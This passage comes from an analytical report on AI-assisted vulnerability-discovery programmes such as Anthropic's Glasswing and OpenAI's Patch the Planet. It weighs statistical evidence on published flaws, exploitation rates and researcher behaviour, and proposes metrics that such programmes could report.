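Chinese firms couldn't use Anthropic's public models or OpenAI's either, so the 120% rise may include more than the effect of Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months before the launch. When Mosk allowed for a separate change starting that month, the rise linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so some of its early results may have been attributed to Opus. Five of the partners were also early participants in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, and the study can't separate that programme's effect from Glasswing's.

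Mosk's second comparison group is 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Intel and SAP, that were not known to be Glasswing members at the launch. They resemble the Glasswing firms more closely and could buy the best public models. Against this group, β is 0.339, a rise of about 40%. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from a fall of about 5% to slightly more than a doubling.

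| Comparison | Estimated rise in published flaws |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms, main estimate | 119% |
| Chinese firms, with more weight on large firms | 211% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for the Glasswing firms' faster growth since 2024 | 99% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for a separate change from February | 63% |
| Large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 only | 40% |

The non-Chinese comparison has to stop in May because some of the 26 firms may have joined Glasswing in June. That leaves only two months after the launch, while a flaw may wait 90 days for publication. The Glasswing firms' lead over the Chinese firms was smaller in April and May than in later months, so the shorter period probably explains part of the gap between 40% and 120%.

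The Chinese comparison is more useful to a government that wants to know what its companies lose without American frontier models. The 40% figure is less certain, but it is more relevant to a vendor that can already buy a good public model and wants to know what a restricted one would add.

### Which flaws, and who found them

The Glasswing firms published about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws relative to the Chinese firms, or about 23 more per firm each month, so the extra flaws were not mainly minor ones. Mosk calls a flaw high-impact if the part of its severity score that measures possible damage is above the median. The scores come from the US National Vulnerability Database or, where it has none, from the organisation that issued the CVE or from CISA. Memory errors roughly doubled, but so did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks.

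The clearest sign that the model helped is the rise in flaws that firms credited to their own staff, from about 4 per firm each month to 32. But reports from outsiders rose from 18 to 54, adding more flaws than the firms' own teams did. The remaining flaws have no named finder. Most outsiders didn't have Mythos Preview, although some of these reports may have come from Anthropic or other partners. The increase in outside reports came mostly from people with no credited flaws in 2024, who were presumably using public models. The firms' access to Mythos Preview can't directly explain those finds, so the 120% figure probably overstates what the partners achieved with it.

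Mosk found no measurable slowdown in repairs. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, the results rule out an increase of more than about 13% in the time Glasswing vendors took to release a fix, relative to other vendors. The estimate for the share of flaws fixed within 90 days is too imprecise to be useful, with a plausible range from 28 percentage points worse to 55 better. Linux distributors, who had no special access, still took a median of one day to pass on fixes for flaws in the Glasswing firms' products.

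These results cover flaws that somebody fixed and published. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May. That is far more than the roughly 470 extra published flaws a month, of any severity, that Mosk's estimate implies for the 13 firms together. Mosk points out that repairs may well be slow for flaws that outsiders can't see yet.

### Did attackers lose anything?

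Mosk combined lists kept by CISA and VulnCheck to find out which flaws attackers had exploited. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting on the day of publication fell by about 70%.

This sounds like a great success for defenders, but the number of exploited flaws did not measurably change. The 13 firms together published about 343 flaws a month before the launch and about 675 a month in April and May. In both periods, attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's flaws within three months:

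before: 6.5 ÷ 343 ≈ 1.9%

after: 6.5 ÷ 675 ≈ 1.0%

The share halves only because the firms published more flaws that attackers weren't using, which protects nobody by itself. In an extreme example, Microsoft's August release fixed 418 flaws, only one of which attackers were known to be using (Marinho, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*). That is 0.2%, but fixing the other 417 did not help a customer whom attackers had already hit through that one flaw.

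If partners were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. Mosk saw no measurable fall, but one would be hard to detect so soon. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month between them, and before the launch attackers had probably already prepared most of those they used in the spring and summer. The counts are also too small to rule out a moderate rise in attacks, though they rule out a doubling. The study therefore doesn't show whether Glasswing prevented attacks.

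The evidence is somewhat reassuring about publication. The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by roughly two thirds compared with the 26 non-Chinese firms, about in line with the number of flaws published, so researchers who write demonstrations evidently kept up. But attackers did not noticeably exploit more flaws, perhaps because they have limited time and already had enough useful ones to choose from.

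### Outside researchers moved to other code

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams from January 2025 to September 2026 to see how they responded to competition from the partners' better-equipped staff. Each had at least one credited flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were as likely as before to have a credited flaw in any given month, so there is no sign that they gave up.

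The change was small in absolute terms because most of these researchers report flaws only occasionally. For the 981 who had found more than half of their 2024 flaws in Glasswing firms' code, the 57% decline amounts to about one fewer flaw there per researcher every two years. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch, since they were already finding gradually fewer flaws in Glasswing code in 2025.

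Competition from newcomers is another possible cause, alongside the partners' use of Mythos Preview. Newcomers reported about four times as many flaws in the Glasswing firms' products as before, so established researchers faced new competition from them as well as from the vendors' own teams. We can't determine from the study which competitors mattered more.

The move to other code may help its users but can also burden its maintainers. If a researcher switches from Windows to the medical-image library, its volunteer maintainer will have more reports to handle and no extra help. The study also counts credited flaws, not earnings. A researcher who finds as many flaws as before could still earn less if the new vendors pay smaller bounties or none.

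### VulnCheck's 442 CVEs

VulnCheck measures Glasswing by counting the CVEs that public records attribute to Anthropic. By 9 November 2026, VulnCheck had found 442, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published that year. Attackers had exploited two of the 442. Garrity, who keeps the count, considers this evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger it described at the launch. Anthropic had not responded to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when the magazine reported the analysis.

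The 442 flaws average 63 a month, far below the roughly 470 extra flaws a month (13 firms times 36) that Mosk's estimate implies. The two figures measure almost entirely different things, because VulnCheck counts flaws that Anthropic found in anyone's software, while Mosk counts flaws that anyone found in the 13 firms' products. If a Microsoft engineer uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in Windows, the credit goes to Microsoft or to nobody, so the flaw appears only in Mosk's figures. If Anthropic finds a flaw in a small open-source library, it appears only in VulnCheck's.

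Credits are also incomplete. In its first count, in April, VulnCheck found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic, but only 40 of them credited Anthropic's researchers and only one named Glasswing. Mosk found that the official CVE records name a finder for just 43% of flaws, and raised that to 73% by searching vendors' advisories, bounty programmes and code changes. Garrity also looks beyond the official records, but nobody can trace a flaw to a model if no document mentions the model. The count of 442 is therefore a minimum for Anthropic's own published finds and shows almost nothing about what its partners achieved.

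The count of two exploited flaws is even harder to interpret. It may be this low because maintainers repaired the other flaws before attackers could use them, as the programme intended, or because attackers never wanted those flaws, which were trivial or too awkward to use.

Outside the largest firms, attackers exploit about 1% of published flaws within 90 days, according to Mosk's figures. At that rate, four or five of the 442 flaws would have been exploited, or somewhat fewer because many had been public for less than 90 days. The difference between that and VulnCheck's count of two could easily be chance, so the count doesn't show that Anthropic's finds are less useful to attackers than other flaws, or that patches arrived unusually fast.

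Other evidence on how serious the flaws were is mixed. Garrity found in September that, of the findings that maintainers scored, they rated only about half as high or critical, which suggests that many were minor. But Mosk checked flaws in the partners' products against the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public forecast of how likely attackers are to use each flaw in the next 30 days. The average forecast did not change after the launch, so the extra flaws looked about as dangerous as the earlier ones. Early forecasts depend heavily on the type of flaw, however, so a flaw that looks dangerous may not be useful in an attack.

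Some of this will become clearer with time, because investigators often detect attacks late. For the exploited flaws in Chinese products, the first public evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after publication. Many of the flaws Anthropic has found are in open-source components deep inside other products, where an attack might also take months to notice. A programme should therefore keep updating its count of exploited flaws for at least a year.

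### Published flaws across the industry

Other measures track published flaws but don't separate firms that had Mythos Preview from firms that didn't. Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 large organisations, mostly technology firms but also four open-source projects, including Linux and Mozilla. The most they had published in one month before the launch was about 490. They published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The organisation that issued the CVE usually assigns the severity rating.

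The rise is too large to be a normal fluctuation, but its cause is less clear. Epoch AI notes that people may have become more interested in looking for flaws. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also suggests that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. Glasswing's usage credits alone could pay for a lot of searching. Epoch AI concluded that nobody could say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

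Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* criticises analysts who pick a group of organisations, add up their figures and announce a spike. When the security data company individually examined the 100 organisations that issue the most CVEs, it found that only 24 had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months. Empirical Security also points out that publishing a CVE is a human process. Issuers argue about what counts as a vulnerability, and some lack the staff to handle every report, so CVE counts can stay flat while discoveries rise.

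That criticism was fair when the company made it, apparently in June, but the rise has since become much broader. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset covering all issuers, lists 17,223 CVEs for November 2026, up from an average of about 4,000 a month in 2025. High- and critical-severity entries grew nearly fivefold. Even VulnCheck, Glasswing's sternest critic, thinks new models helped suppliers and researchers find and fix flaws they would otherwise have missed, and it reports a 476% increase at GitHub.

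The broad increase makes any single programme harder to judge. By November, defenders could use Mythos models through several routes, OpenAI's models through others, and capable open-weight models without anyone's permission. Before the launch, for example, Oracle published 28 flaws a month. From June to September it published 719 a month, a steeper rise than at any of the 13 Glasswing firms. Oracle was not one of the named launch partners, and Anthropic has not published the full list of members, so outsiders can't tell whether Oracle's results are evidence of what Glasswing achieved or of what a company can do without it.

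### OpenAI's results

OpenAI publishes less data for such comparisons. In the first week of Patch the Planet, engineers submitted 64 proposed code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). OpenAI's Daybreak page now lists 41 projects, 858 issues, 263 patches and 143 patches that maintainers have accepted.

The 143 accepted patches are the most useful of these figures because a maintainer had to agree that each change was worth making. They are 54% of the patches produced and equal to 17% of the 858 issues. OpenAI's page is undated and doesn't show how many of the issues anyone had confirmed as vulnerabilities. In their review, Lbath and colleagues counted 2,118 reports from the same programme by November, so the page is probably out of date or uses a different definition.

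OpenAI's largest number comes from Codex Security. The tool had scanned more than 30 million commits in 30,000 codebases, and OpenAI counts more than 500,000 findings as fixed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them*. Software automatically decided which findings counted as fixed. A finding might disappear because a developer repaired the flaw, but also because someone deleted the file for another reason or because the flaw was never real. Checking a random sample by hand would help estimate how many of the 500,000 were real repairs.

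Maintainers' opinions are useful too, if the programme doesn't choose which ones to publish. Trail of Bits quotes a maintainer whose project had a security audit the year before and had since received many AI-written reports. Patch the Planet still found nine new vulnerabilities there in four days, and the maintainer thought its reports were better than all the others that year. But Trail of Bits helps run the programme and chose the quotation. A short survey of every participating maintainer, including those who left, would be more convincing.

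No study like Mosk's seems to exist for OpenAI's programmes. Such a study would be difficult because access came in several stages and thousands of people could apply. OpenAI could make it easier by publishing when each organisation joined, at least for those that agree to be named.

### What a programme should report

A programme can't report the number of attacks it prevented, but it can publish figures that narrow down the answer.

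| Measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Members and the date each one got access | Whether members changed more than similar organisations outside |
| Code searched, money spent and confirmed findings | Whether a rise comes from a better model or a bigger budget |
| Overlap between two independent searches of the same code | Roughly how many flaws remain |
| Share of each month's reports with a released fix after 90 days | Whether repair keeps up with discovery |
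| Share of affected systems with the fix after 30 and 90 days | Whether users are protected yet |
| Number of exploited flaws in members' products, with zero-days listed separately | Whether attackers are losing opportunities |
| Maintainers' hours and outside researchers' bounties | Whether the programme shifts costs onto other people |

Programmes already publish parts of the second and fourth measures, such as true positive rates and counts of patches. They publish the others less often, and the measure of installed fixes probably matters most to users. Mosk's study covers only the time until the vendor releases a fix, so it misses the months that installation can take. A vendor whose product checks for updates can often count the installed versions. Scanning companies can do the same for servers on the public internet.

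Estimating how many flaws remain takes two searches by teams that don't share results. If the first finds 60 flaws, the second finds 50 and 30 are the same, a standard estimate of the total is:

60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

In this invented example, the two teams have found 80 different flaws, so about 20 should remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same difficult flaws, as two copies of one model probably would. It is better if the teams use models from different developers, or if human experts search a small part of the code as the second team. Repeating the exercise a year later would show whether the code has fewer flaws or developers are adding them as fast as others remove them.

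A programme with too many qualified applicants could measure the effect of access by admitting them in random order. Anthropic, for example, could have split the organisations it invited in June at random, admitting half immediately and the rest three months later. Until the second half joined, access to the model would have been the only systematic difference between the groups, so evaluators would not have had to compare companies as different as Google and a Chinese router maker. Because random assignment might delay access for an important vendor, a programme could admit the few most critical vendors directly and randomise the others.

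Whenever attackers exploit a new flaw in a partner's product, the partner should check whether its own search had already found it. If the flaw was waiting in the backlog, the partner needs faster triage or repair. If the model had searched that code and missed the flaw, the partner needs a better search. With only about four zero-days a month among the 13 firms, these checks would take little work.

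The same approach could produce direct evidence of prevention. Investigators sometimes recover attackers' tools from a compromised computer. Those tools might contain an exploit for a flaw that a partner had found with the model and patched. If the attackers wrote the exploit before the patch came out, the patch disabled an exploit they already had. Even a handful of such cases would be stronger evidence of prevention than another thousand published flaws.
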